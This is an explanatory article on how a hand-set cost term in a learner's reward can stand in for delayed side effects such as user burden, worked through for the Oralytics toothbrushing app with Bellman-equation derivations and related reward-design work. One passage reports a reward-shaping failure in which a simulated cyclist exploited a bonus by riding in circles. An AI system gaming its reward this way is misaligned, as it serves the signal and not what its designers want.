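# Penalising delayed side effects of an agent's actions with a cost term in its reward

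## What is a delayed side effect, and why does one-step learning miss it?

A delayed side effect is an unwanted change that an automated decision-maker causes with one action and that does harm at later ones. For example, a health reminder from a phone app tends to help in the hour after it arrives, but people who get too many may stop reacting, so later reminders achieve little. A program that learns only from what happens straight after each reminder doesn't attribute that loss to the reminders that caused it, so it keeps sending them. Designers can correct this by subtracting a hand-set penalty from the program's score whenever such harm is likely. Researchers in mobile health have worked out this idea in detail, and related ideas exist in AI safety, where the concern is damage that a system's instructions never mentioned.

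### Agents, states and rewards

Reinforcement learning methods train a program to make a series of decisions using numerical feedback. At each decision time the program, or *agent*, reads the *state*, the variables that describe the present situation. It then picks an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when things have gone better. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, often with some randomness. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app whose action is to send a health notification or not, and whose state might include the person's heart rate and reported stress.

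In a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, each action yields a reward and changes the probabilities of the next state. ("Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action.) In a *contextual bandit*, the action yields a reward but does not affect the next state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of online advertising, where the state describes the web page, the action is the choice of advertisement, and the reward is a click. Treating each page view as unaffected by earlier choices is a reasonable simplification there. More generally, *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) reports that contextual bandits show great promise in domains where actions have little influence on later situations.

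Gazi and colleagues contrast sending messages to one person over many weeks with a trial that assigns each new participant to a treatment once. The trial fits the bandit model well, since one participant's treatment does not affect the next participant. A series of decisions about the same person probably does not fit. This is easy to overlook because "contextual bandit" names both a kind of environment and a class of algorithms. A designer can use a bandit algorithm on people whose state depends on past actions, and it will still run, but it will calculate as if that dependence were zero.

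### Looking ahead, in symbols

An agent in an MDP has to weigh immediate rewards against later ones. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power *k*. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth about 0.86 at the start. One can also read γ as the chance that the process continues for another step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is called myopic.

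The *value function* V(s) is the expected total of discounted future rewards from state s. For an agent that always chooses as well as possible, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The most an agent can expect from a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the states that action may lead to. Because V appears on both sides, the equation reduces a plan over hundreds of steps to a comparison over one step, provided that the agent knows the value of the states it might reach next.

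Suppose now that p(s′ | s, a) is the same for every action. The second term then adds the same amount to each option and drops out of the comparison, as it also does at γ = 0. What remains is the bandit's rule, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. With only two actions, to prompt or not to prompt, the rule turns on a single quantity, the *advantage*: the expected immediate gain from acting over not acting in a given state. If it is positive, prompt. (Textbooks, Murphy's included, often use "advantage" for a difference in long-run value. Work on mobile health also uses it for the immediate gain, and that is the meaning needed here.)

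### What repeated prompts do to people

A delayed effect is the influence of a present action on later outcomes, or on how well later actions work. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) were concerned about two causes of such effects when they designed the learner for Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. *User burden* is the annoyance or effort that an intervention imposes, which can make a person less responsive. *Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, and it can happen without annoyance, as when a person stops noticing their phone buzz. Both make later prompts work less well, so they look the same in the data.

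Trella and colleagues also assumed, on the advice of their domain experts, that a message can never worsen the brushing session that follows it. This assumption is plausible. If it holds, the true advantage of sending a message over not sending one is never negative, whatever the user's state, so a one-step learner has no reason to withhold one.

An earlier simulation, in *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions* (2017), shows the same problem. Each suggestion to exercise raised a simulated user's disengagement at the next decision, by an amount that ranged from zero to large. The larger this effect, the further the learned policy strayed from the best one. The paper points to the "near-sightedness" of the bandit algorithm, which did not account for disengagement at the next decision.

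It is less clear how common the problem is among real users. *Development, implementation and evaluation of a smartphone application* reports a trial among Indian office workers whose phones prompted them to break up long periods of sitting, 138 times a month for six months. The share of prompts they acted on fell every month, from 77% in the first to 31% in the last. Habituation could explain this decline, but so could fading enthusiasm for a new app, and the trial cannot distinguish between them because it had only one group, which received prompts at a constant rate.

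Other trials found no such decline. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* describes an experiment with 349 users of Drink Less, an app for cutting down on alcohol. Each evening for 30 days, the experimenters decided at random whether each user would get a notification. A notification made users about three and a half times as likely to open the app within the hour, and the researchers detected no significant change in that effect over the month. This is better evidence than a falling curve because randomisation separates the effect of the notification from the user's general interest. However, 30 days is short, and users got no notification on about 40% of evenings. *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage*, an exploratory trial of a stress-management app, likewise found that people who got daily notifications viewed and acted on about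 the same percentage of them as people who got them occasionally, though some participants complained about repetitive content.

So a designer should treat burden as a hypothesis to test for each app and schedule, and should expect the data to be hard to interpret. A missing response can mean that the person has disengaged (Zhao, 2026, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*), so an analyst who drops missing responses or codes them as neutral can hide the cases where the harm was greatest.

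### Where delay fits among side effects

A side effect is a change caused by the agent that its stated objective neither asks for nor counts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase stands in the way, and the robot knocks it over because the reward depends only on the box. An agent whose objective covers only one aspect of a large environment is indifferent to the rest.

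Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, sort unwanted side effects by seven properties: severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity (whether the effect always follows or only sometimes), observability, and whether the effect stops the agent from finishing its task. A smashed vase and a worn-out user would differ on several of these, including reversibility, since only the user might recover, and observability, since a camera can see the vase but nobody measures weariness directly. None of the seven properties covers timing, so the taxonomy doesn't capture that the vase breaks at once while the weariness builds up over days.

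The broken vase never affects the robot's score, however long the robot works, but tiredness does affect the app's score, because tired users brush less in response to later prompts. Whether tiredness counts as a side effect therefore depends on the period over which we add up the reward. The reward over a whole study already includes the damage, but the reward for a single decision leaves it out, just as the robot's score leaves out the vase. An agent that looked far enough ahead would avoid the harm without being told to.

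It also gives them a reason to separate the true target from the surrogate reward, which are usually the same. The *true target* is the outcome that the designers want to maximise and by which they judge the agent, such as total seconds of good brushing over a study. The *surrogate reward* is the signal from which the agent learns. Trella and colleagues deliberately train their learner on brushing quality minus a cost, but evaluate it on brushing quality alone. The cost is meant only to increase total brushing, so a cost that lowers it has failed. The true target can itself be a poor choice, and Zhao warns that rewards in this field are often short-term behavioural proxies whose link to lasting health is a separate question.

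### A two-state example

This example uses invented numbers to quantify the failure. Suppose a user is either fresh or tired. Prompting a fresh user adds 30 seconds of brushing, prompting a tired user adds 5 seconds, and not prompting adds nothing. A prompt leaves the user tired at the next decision, and no prompt leaves the user fresh. The user starts fresh, and there are 140 decisions, two a day for ten weeks.

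The one-step learner compares immediate gains. Prompting gains 30 seconds from a fresh user and 5 from a tired one, while resting gains 0, so the learner prompts every time. It collects 30 seconds once and 5 seconds on each of the other 139 occasions, for a total of 725 seconds. With a schedule that alternates between prompting and resting, the user is fresh at each of the 70 prompts, and the total is 2,100 seconds.

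| Schedule | Prompts sent | Seconds gained |
|---|---|---|
| Always prompt | 140 | 725 |
| Prompt twice, then rest | 94 | 1,645 |
| Alternate prompt and rest | 70 | 2,100 |
| Never prompt | 0 | 0 |

Half the prompts produce almost three times the brushing. (A perfect planner would do slightly better still, with 2,105, by prompting at the very last decision, when tiredness no longer costs anything.)

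More data would not help the one-step learner, because it maximises the wrong quantity. Even with perfectly accurate estimates of 30 and 5 seconds, it will still prompt every time. Hiding the difference between fresh and tired users would not help either, since any average of 30 and 5 is positive. An experiment that randomised single prompts and measured the next brushing session would correctly find that one prompt improves that session.

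Very little foresight is enough to change the decision. Suppose the user is tired and the agent has two decisions to make. Prompting both times gains 5 seconds and then 5 more, while resting first and then prompting gains nothing and then 30 seconds. Both plans leave the user tired, so they don't differ after that. With a discount factor γ, resting first is better when 30γ > 5 + 5γ, or γ > 0.2. A suitable cost on prompting a tired user would make even the one-step learner choose to rest.

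The result depends on the numbers. If a tired user still gained 20 seconds from a prompt, constant prompting would yield 2,810 seconds, compared with 2,100 for alternation, and the one-step learner would be right. The conflicting trials on notifications matter because delayed effects can exist and still be too weak to justify withholding prompts.

### Three remedies

To get the alternating schedule, a designer can have the agent learn how prompts move people between states, as well as what each prompt gains, and plan with the Bellman equation. This is easy in the two-state example, but real users have many states and noisy measurements, and Trella and colleagues did not expect to collect enough data per person to learn the extra parameters. Gazi and colleagues explain that a shorter horizon, such as a one-step learner's, biases the agent towards short-term outcomes but reduces the variance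 of what it learns, which may improve early decisions, when there is little data.

Another remedy keeps the one-step learner but penalises a named harm. Someone who knows the users specifies when a prompt is likely to wear them out, and the program subtracts a fixed amount from the reward in those cases. The agent has nothing more to learn, but the designer has to identify the harm correctly in advance. Amodei and colleagues show the difficulty with their vase example. A designer can penalise breaking the vase, but a room holds many other things to break, and listing them all may not be feasible.

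That difficulty motivates the remaining remedy, penalising impact in general. An impact measure penalises the agent for how far its actions change the world, or the options available to it, relative to some baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces this work from early penalties on irreversible or large-scale changes. The designer no longer has to list the harms but must formally define what counts as a change, and a general measure may not detect something as slight as a person's growing indifference to a buzzing phone.

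## How was the cost term built for the toothbrushing app Oralytics?

Oralytics is meant for people at risk of dental disease, each of whom gets an electric toothbrush with sensors. In 2022, Trella and colleagues published their design for the learning algorithm that decides when the app sends prompts. The clinical trial used most of that design, but with a different size of cost.

### The decision and the outcome

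Twice a day, the learner either sends a prompt (A = 1) or doesn't (A = 0), an hour before the user's usual morning or evening brushing time. That makes 140 decisions per user over 70 days, and the designers planned for about 72 users. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that other software, not the learner, draws the message at random from a large pool, so a user is very unlikely to see the same one twice. If users habituate, it is probably to the prompting itself and not to a repeated message.

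The true target is total brushing quality over the 140 sessions. Quality in one session is

$$Q = \min(B - P,\ 180)$$

where B is the brushing time in seconds and P is the time spent pressing too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 15 of them scores 115, and someone who skips the session scores 0. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap at 180 means that the learner gains nothing from over-brushing. (The team also considered scoring how evenly people brushed the four quarters of the mouth, but the sensors captured this in only about 82% of pilot sessions.)

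Skipped sessions make Q very noisy. In ROBAS 3, an earlier study with the same sensors and no prompts, users skipped 48% of sessions. Scores jump between zero and about two minutes, and 140 scores per person is not much data for detecting an effect of a few seconds.

The learner trains on the surrogate reward

$$R = Q - C$$

where C is the cost term. C is zero whenever the learner doesn't prompt. When it does, C is either zero or a fixed number of seconds, depending on how well the user has been brushing and how many prompts they have had lately. Trella and colleagues describe it as a crude proxy for the delayed effects that the Bellman equation would take into account.

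### How the learner chooses

The learner predicts R from a short description of the situation. Four features go into its estimate of what a prompt adds: a constant, the time of day (morning or evening), a weighted average of the user's recent brushing, and the *dosage*, a weighted average of how often the app recently prompted the user. A fifth feature, whether it is a weekend, helps only to predict how well the user brushes in general. With f(S) for the list of four and m(S) for the list of five, the model is

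$$R = m(S)^\top \alpha_0 + \pi\, f(S)^\top \alpha_1 + (A - \pi)\, f(S)^\top \beta + \varepsilon$$

Here π is the learner's probability of prompting, ε is noise, and α₀, α₁ and β are lists of weights that the learner must estimate. The product of f(S) and β is the advantage, which here is what remains after subtracting the cost.

Using A − π in place of A is called *action centering*. A simpler model would use A itself, but errors in how it predicts ordinary brushing could then distort the estimated effect of a prompt. A − π averages to zero in any given state, so these errors are uncorrelated with it. The middle term, with its own weights α₁, restores the average effect of prompting that the centering removes.

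The estimation method is Bayesian linear regression. The learner starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights that expresses what the designers believed beforehand. They centred the prior for β on zero, with a standard deviation of about 30 seconds for each weight, because neither of their earlier studies had sent any prompts. Once a week the learner combines the prior with all the data so far to get the *posterior*, an updated distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ:

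$$\Sigma_{\text{post}} = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi + \Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_{\text{post}} = \Sigma_{\text{post}}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top \mathbf{R} + \Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\mu_{\text{prior}}\Big)$$

Φ holds the inputs from every past decision, **R** holds the surrogate rewards that followed, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The posterior narrows as data accumulates, but more slowly when the noise is larger. The designers set σ at about 58 seconds, so a single session provides very little information.

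The learner decides whether to prompt by *posterior sampling*, which means it prompts with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the advantage is positive. If the posterior for the advantage in some state has a mean of 6 seconds and a standard deviation of 6, the learner prompts with probability of about 0.84. With a mean of −12 seconds, that probability would be about 0.02, but the designers kept the simulated learner's prompting probability between 0.1 and 0.9. They did so because analysts can work out the effect of prompts after a study only if users in every kind of state sometimes got one and sometimes didn't.

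All users share one set of weights. This pooling gives the learner up to 72 × 140 = 10,080 decisions to learn from instead of 140. However, two users with the same features get the same prompting probability, even if one of them tires of prompts much faster. The designers accepted this because the data were very noisy. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, later checked the choice in a simulation built from trial data. Pooling did slightly better, with an average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds per session, against 69.4 for a separate learner per person.

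### Counting recent prompts and recent brushing

The cost depends on two running averages, both of which look back over the last 14 decisions, or one week:

$$\bar A_t = c\sum_{j=1}^{14}\gamma^{\,j-1}A_{t-j}, \qquad \bar B_t = c\sum_{j=1}^{14}\gamma^{\,j-1}Q_{t-j}, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{13}{14}, \quad c = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{14}}$$

Ā is the dosage, from 0 (no prompts all week) to 1 (a prompt every time). B̄ is average brushing quality, from 0 to 180 seconds. The constant c, about 0.111, makes the 14 weights add up to 1. (This γ discounts the past and is not the discount factor for future rewards.)

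Trella and colleagues discounted older slots because they expected recent prompts to say more about burden and habituation than earlier ones. The newest slot has a weight of 0.111 and the oldest 0.042, so yesterday evening counts about 2.6 times as much as a morning a week ago. As a result, equal numbers of prompts can give quite different dosages. Seven prompts in the latest seven slots give

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{7}}{1-\gamma^{14}} \approx 0.63$$

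whereas seven prompts in the oldest seven slots give the remainder, about 0.37.

### The two-part cost

When the learner sends a prompt, the cost is

$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbb{1}[\bar B > b]\;\mathbb{1}[\bar A > a_1] \;+\; \xi_2\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A > a_2]$$

The symbol 𝟙[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The part weighted by ξ₁ applies to users who already brush well. It starts at a dosage of a₁ = 0.5, roughly a prompt half the time, because the designers believed these users have less patience for prompts. The part weighted by ξ₂ applies to everyone and starts at a₂ = 0.8, because they believed prompts that frequent would tire any user. An earlier learning algorithm for HeartSteps, a physical-activity app, also had a term for delayed effects, but it depended only on past prompts, not on how the user was doing.

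The threshold for brushing well is b = 111 seconds, the median brushing time in ROBAS 2, an earlier study of 32 people. Skipped sessions count as zeros in the average B̄, which makes the threshold stricter. Someone who skipped the most recent session but brushed for the full 120 seconds in every session before it has an average of about 107 seconds and no longer counts as brushing well.

After simulations, the designers planned to set both weights at 100 seconds. That gives the following costs for one prompt:

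| Dosage before the prompt | Good brusher (B̄ above 111) | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.8 | 100 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 200 | 100 |

If the learner prompts a good brusher again after seven prompts in the latest seven slots (0.63), the cost term therefore subtracts 100 seconds from its reward. If the seven prompts were in the oldest slots instead (0.37), the term subtracts nothing. For a user who isn't a good brusher, it subtracts nothing in either case.

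If a user has had no prompts for a week and the app then prompts them at every opportunity, their dosage passes 0.5 after six prompts and 0.8 after ten. A good brusher starts to incur a cost from the seventh prompt, after three days, and everyone else from the eleventh, after five. After constant prompting, the dosage takes one day without prompts to fall below 0.8 and three to fall below 0.5.

Strict alternation, the better schedule in the two-state example, narrowly avoids the penalty for good brushers. When each prompt is due, the previous slot was a rest and the dosage is 13/27, or about 0.48, so the prompt carries no penalty. Right after a prompt, the dosage is 14/27, or about 0.52, and a second prompt in a row would incur a penalty of 100.

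### What a cost of 100 seconds means for a prompt

The surrogate reward is in seconds of brushing, so a cost of 100 means a prompt has to add more than 100 seconds to the next session before it looks worthwhile. Suppose a good brusher with a dosage of 0.6 gets a prompt and scores 130 seconds. The learner records a reward of 30. Suppose also that the same person would have scored 120 without the prompt, and the learner would have recorded all 120. The prompt added 10 seconds of brushing but lowered the recorded reward by 90. The team still counts all 130 seconds because it judges by the true target.

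Few prompts could overcome a cost of 100 seconds. A good brusher already averages more than 111 seconds and can't score above 180, so a prompt can add at most 69 seconds in a typical session. For someone else with a dosage above 0.8, a prompt might add more than 100 seconds if it got them to brush when they would have skipped the session. But if that session is worth 120 seconds, the prompt would have to succeed more than 83% of the time to outweigh the cost, which is a lot to expect of a phone notification. The cost is therefore close to a ban on prompting once a user passes a threshold, though the probability of a prompt never drops below 0.1.

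### Are there really no extra parameters?

Trella and colleagues say that the cost term adds no parameters for the learner to estimate. This is true of the weights, since the model has 13 (five in α₀, four in α₁ and four in β) whether or not the cost is zero.

However, the designers had to choose six numbers by hand: the look-back window of 14 slots (which determines γ), the thresholds 111, 0.5 and 0.8, and the two weights of 100. They also chose the form of the rule, which changes the penalty in sudden steps. Unlike learned weights, these choices don't improve as data come in. If most users tire at a dosage of 0.3, the learner will still treat prompts at 0.4 as carrying no penalty, however much evidence of fatigue accumulates. The team can't easily correct this during a registered trial, because changing the algorithm partway through makes the results hard to replicate.

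The cost term also has a less obvious drawback. The learner gets the cost only through rewards from which the software has already subtracted it, and must fit it with the same few weights that describe the effect of prompts on brushing. Its estimate of the advantage is a linear function of B̄ and Ā, so it can't jump at 0.5 or 0.8, or apply a penalty only when the user both brushes well and has had many prompts. As a result, some of the fitted penalty falls on users just below a threshold, and users just above one get less than the full 100.

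When Trella and colleagues relate the cost to planning, they treat the learner as if it compared the effect on brushing with the exact cost in each state, but the regression only approximates that cost. A designer could use the exact cost by fitting the model to Q alone and subtracting the known cost at decision time, which would also add no learned weights.

Learning the cost from rewards also takes time, because nothing in the rewards discourages prompting until some prompts have been penalised. The delay should be short in the 2022 design. With a prior centred on zero, the learner starts by prompting half the time, which puts the dosage around 0.5, so about half of a good brusher's early prompts would be penalised. Pooling also helps, because later users benefit from the penalties that earlier users triggered.

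### The version that ran in the trial

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people, 72 of whom provided usable data. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the final design, which kept the look-back window and all three thresholds but reduced both cost weights, especially the one that applies to everyone.

| | 2022 design | Trial version |
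|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 13 | 15 |
| Limits on prompting probability | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Thresholds b, a₁, a₂ | 111, 0.5, 0.8 | 111, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Cost weights ξ₁, ξ₂ | 100, 100 | 80, 40 |
| Cost for a good brusher, dosage above 0.5 | 100 | 80 |
| Cost for a good brusher, dosage above 0.8 | 200 | 120 |
| Cost for anyone else, dosage above 0.8 | 100 | 40 |

The two extra learned weights come from changes to the features, not from the cost. The team replaced the weekend feature with one for whether the user had opened the app the day before, and used all five features in each of the model's three parts, for a total of 15 weights.

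The team lowered the cost weights after a 35-day pilot with nine people. Users with a higher dosage of prompts brushed for longer, which suggested that no penalty was necessary. But the data also implied that prompts made the next session worse. The team considered this nonsensical, so they didn't trust the pilot enough to drop the cost, and settled on smaller weights that still did well in simulation. This seems a reasonable compromise, though the evidence is thin. An early version of the learner had chosen the pilot's prompts, so good brushing may have led to more prompts instead of the other way round.

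The change matters a great deal for users who aren't good brushers. With a 40-second penalty, a prompt is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-three chance of producing a 120-second session that the user would otherwise have skipped, which is at least conceivable. For good brushers, the 80-second penalty still exceeds the 69 seconds they have left to gain, so prompts remain nearly banned.

The trial version also turned the posterior into a prompting probability more gradually. When the advantage is close to zero, ordinary posterior sampling can settle on very different probabilities in two runs of the same trial. Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024), in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, show that standard estimates of a treatment's effect can then disagree between runs, however many people take part. The Oralytics team therefore used a smooth curve that rises from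 0.2 to 0.8 and passes through 0.3 where the advantage is exactly zero. (Anyone who reproduces the curve should note that Trella and colleagues give its shift constant as 3 in the text and 5 in the figure. Only 5 yields the stated 0.3.)

The new upper limit equals the threshold a₂. Even if the learner prompts a user at the maximum rate, the user's average dosage is only 0.8, so they are above the threshold only about half the time. The part of the cost that applies to everybody therefore had little further effect.

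Trella and colleagues report that, besides using the cost term, staff guarded against too many prompts by checking each person's number of prompts every day and contacting the engineers if it was too high or too low. As another safeguard, the software drew up a schedule for the next 70 days every morning, so that prompts would continue if something failed. But a phone fetched the new schedule only when its user opened the app, and after the first two weeks each schedule prompted with probability 0.5, whatever the user's dosage. The cost term therefore stopped affecting the prompts of users who hadn't opened the app for more than two weeks, and these may well have been the people whom the prompts had worn out.

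The cost term seldom applied for most users. Trella and colleagues report that the upper quartile of dosage in the trial was about 45%, below both thresholds, so the cost term for sending a prompt would have been zero at roughly three quarters or more of decisions.

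## Why can a cost on the present action stand in for its future effects?

The Oralytics learner considers only the next brushing session, but its designers wanted it to act as if it planned further ahead. A cost term can achieve this because the learner has only two options, to send a prompt or not. To choose between them, an agent that plans ahead needs only one number about the future, the amount by which prompting now reduces later reward. If a designer supplies that number as a cost on prompting, a one-step learner can choose as well as a planner.

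### From the Bellman equation to a threshold

Let r(s, 1) be the expected immediate result of prompting in state s and r(s, 0) the expected result of not prompting, both measured in the true target. According to the Bellman equation, an agent that looks ahead should prompt when

$$r(s,1) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(S') \mid s, 1] \;>\; r(s,0) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(S') \mid s, 0]$$

where S′ is the next state and 𝔼 denotes the average over the states that each action may lead to. Moving the immediate terms to the left and the future terms to the right gives

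$$r(s,1) - r(s,0) \;>\; \eta(s), \qquad \eta(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S') \mid s, 0] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S') \mid s, 1]$$

The left side is the advantage. On the right, η(s) is the discounted value of the future after not prompting, minus the same value after prompting. The planner therefore prompts when the immediate gain exceeds the future loss.

A bandit algorithm in effect sets η(s) to zero everywhere, so it prompts whenever the advantage is positive.

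Now subtract a cost C(s) from the reward whenever the learner prompts. The one-step learner compares r(s, 1) − C(s) with r(s, 0), so it prompts when

$$r(s,1) - r(s,0) \;>\; C(s)$$

This is the planner's rule with C in place of η. If C(s) = η(s) in every state, the two rules always agree and the one-step learner is optimal. Trella and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix. (Their main text leaves out the factor γ, which the appendix includes.)

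η rests on the assumption that the agent will choose well at every later decision. A one-step learner usually doesn't, but it will if the cost is exact in every state, because its later choices are then optimal too.

The learner makes the right choice in a state as long as C(s) and η(s) are both above or both below the advantage, even if they aren't equal. For example, if prompting gains 5 seconds now and loses 14 later, a cost of 6 and a cost of 600 both lead to the correct decision.

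### The exact cost in the two-state example

In the earlier example, a prompt gains 30 seconds from a fresh user and 5 from a tired one. It leaves the user tired, and a rest leaves the user fresh. Take a discount factor of 0.9 and, for now, suppose the decisions go on forever. If the agent alternates between prompting and resting, the values satisfy

$$V(\text{fresh}) = 30 + 0.9\,V(\text{tired}), \qquad V(\text{tired}) = 0.9\,V(\text{fresh})$$

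Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(fresh) = 30/0.19, or about 157.9, and V(tired) is about 142.1. The exact cost is then

$$\eta = 0.9 \times (157.9 - 142.1) \approx 14.2$$

The cost is the same in both states because the next state depends only on the action. A fresh user's 30 seconds exceed the cost of 14.2 and a tired user's 5 seconds don't, so alternating is optimal.

A prompt gains 25 seconds less from a tired user than from a fresh one, but the cost is smaller than that because a good planner never prompts a tired user. It rests once and gets its 30 seconds one decision later, so the effect of tiredness is mostly a delay. For any discount factor γ above 0.2, the exact cost is 30γ/(1 + γ), which is 14.9 at γ = 0.99 and never more than 15.

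A designer who didn't know this number could still do well by charging the same amount for every prompt:

| Constant cost per prompt | Fresh user | Tired user | Discounted seconds gained, starting fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Prompt | Prompt | 75 |
| Between 5 and 30 | Prompt | Rest | 157.9 |
| Above 30 | Rest | Rest | 0 |

A wide range of costs works well because prompts are much more effective on fresh users than on tired ones. The range would be narrow if the gains from prompting the two groups were similar. Setting the cost too high is worse than setting it too low, because it loses all of the possible gain rather than about half. The opposite would be true for an app whose users uninstall it after too many prompts.

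The table assumes that the learner's estimates of the gains are exact. Trella and colleagues show that, with posterior sampling, the learner's chance of prompting equals the probability, given its data, that the gain in brushing exceeds the cost. The size of the cost therefore matters even within the good range. Suppose the learner's estimates of 30 and 5 seconds each have a standard deviation of 10. At a cost of 14.2, it prompts a fresh user 94% of the time and a tired one 18% of the time. At a cost of 29, also in the good range, it almost never prompts a tired user, but it prompts a fresh one only 54% of the time.

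### Rewards made for limited agents

The idea of training an agent on something other than what its designers want is older than its use in mobile health. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, states it in general form. The designers have a score U for everything that happens while the agent runs. They choose the agent's reward R from some set 𝓡 of candidates so as to maximise that score:

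$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big]$$

Here G(R) is the agent that learns from the reward R, M is its environment, and h is the history that results when the agent acts in M. If the candidate rewards include the designers' own, the best candidate can't do worse than theirs. In the Oralytics terms, U is the true target and R is the surrogate reward.

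The best reward can reverse the designers' preferences. In one of Sorg's simulations, an agent on a small grid could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designers, or carry a worm to a pond and use it to eat a fish, worth 1. Fishing took about 12,000 steps to learn. For agents with a lifetime between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward that Sorg found heavily penalised eating fish, because the agent had time to learn fishing but not to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favoured eating fish and penalised eating worms. Agents that learned from the designers' own preferences did better by fishing only once their lifetime reached about 40,000 steps.

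Sorg argues that only limited agents benefit from a redesigned reward, and tested this with a simulated bird looking for worms at the ends of corridors. From the worst position, the bird has to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. Sorg varied how far it could look and searched for the best reward, allowing a bonus for moves the bird hadn't made recently. The bonus could help birds that looked fewer than eight steps ahead, but birds that looked eight or more gained nothing from a redesigned reward.

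This supports using a cost term with a bandit, which looks only one step ahead. It also means the right cost depends on both the learner and the users. The 14.2 seconds in the example measure a prompt's effect on later brushing. A learner that could estimate that effect would need no cost term, even if the prompts were very annoying.

Trella and colleagues say they build on Sorg's approach and on related work in robotics. A common method in robotics is *model predictive control*, in which the robot plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. In *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021) simulated a self-driving car stuck behind a slower one. Changing lanes incurs a penalty at first because the car has to cross the lane line, and the benefit of a higher speed comes later. The car planned only 5 steps ahead in a task that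 lasted 15, so it slowed down and stayed in its lane.

The team then searched for a *surrogate cost*, a different set of penalties to make the same short-sighted planner drive better. They tried 85 candidates in the simulator and judged each by the true cost of the whole drive. The best one penalised the car for staying in the centre of its lane, which made it change lanes, and lowered the true cost by 86%. Adding a learned estimate of future cost to the end of each short plan, a more conventional remedy, lowered it by 60%, and combining the two methods lowered it by 80%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, but if all three figures have the same baseline, the surrogate cost alone did better than the combination.

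Jain and colleagues also observe that a perfect surrogate always exists, since one can penalise any departure from the best possible driving. This is useless in practice because specifying the penalty requires already knowing the best driving. A surrogate found by search may also fail outside the conditions of the search. In a harder scenario, where the car had to wait to see which lane another driver would choose, surrogates tuned on fewer than five starting positions often did worse than the true cost on new ones.

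### Shaping the reward with a potential

Another way to alter a reward is *reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards to guide a learner. Some forms come with a guarantee, but shaping easily goes wrong. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it received a bonus for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away.

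Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to rule this out. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds to each reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Riding towards the goal then earns a bonus, and riding away loses it. The additions along any path cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent's actions don't affect. The best policy therefore stays the best, whichever potential the designer chooses. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of addition can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment.

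The most useful potential is the optimal value function itself, Φ = V. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, point out that one-step choice then becomes optimal. In the two-state example, the shaped rewards are:

| State | Prompt | Rest | Prompt minus rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 30 + 127.9 − 157.9 = 0 | 142.1 − 157.9 = −15.8 | 15.8 |
| Tired | 5 + 127.9 − 142.1 = −9.2 | 142.1 − 142.1 = 0 | −9.2 |

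The best action always earns 0 and the other earns less, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. The last column equals the advantage minus the exact cost (30 − 14.2 and 5 − 14.2). This holds in general because −V(s) is the same for both actions and cancels, leaving the advantage minus η(s). An exact cost on prompting is therefore equivalent to shaping with the optimal value function for a one-step learner.

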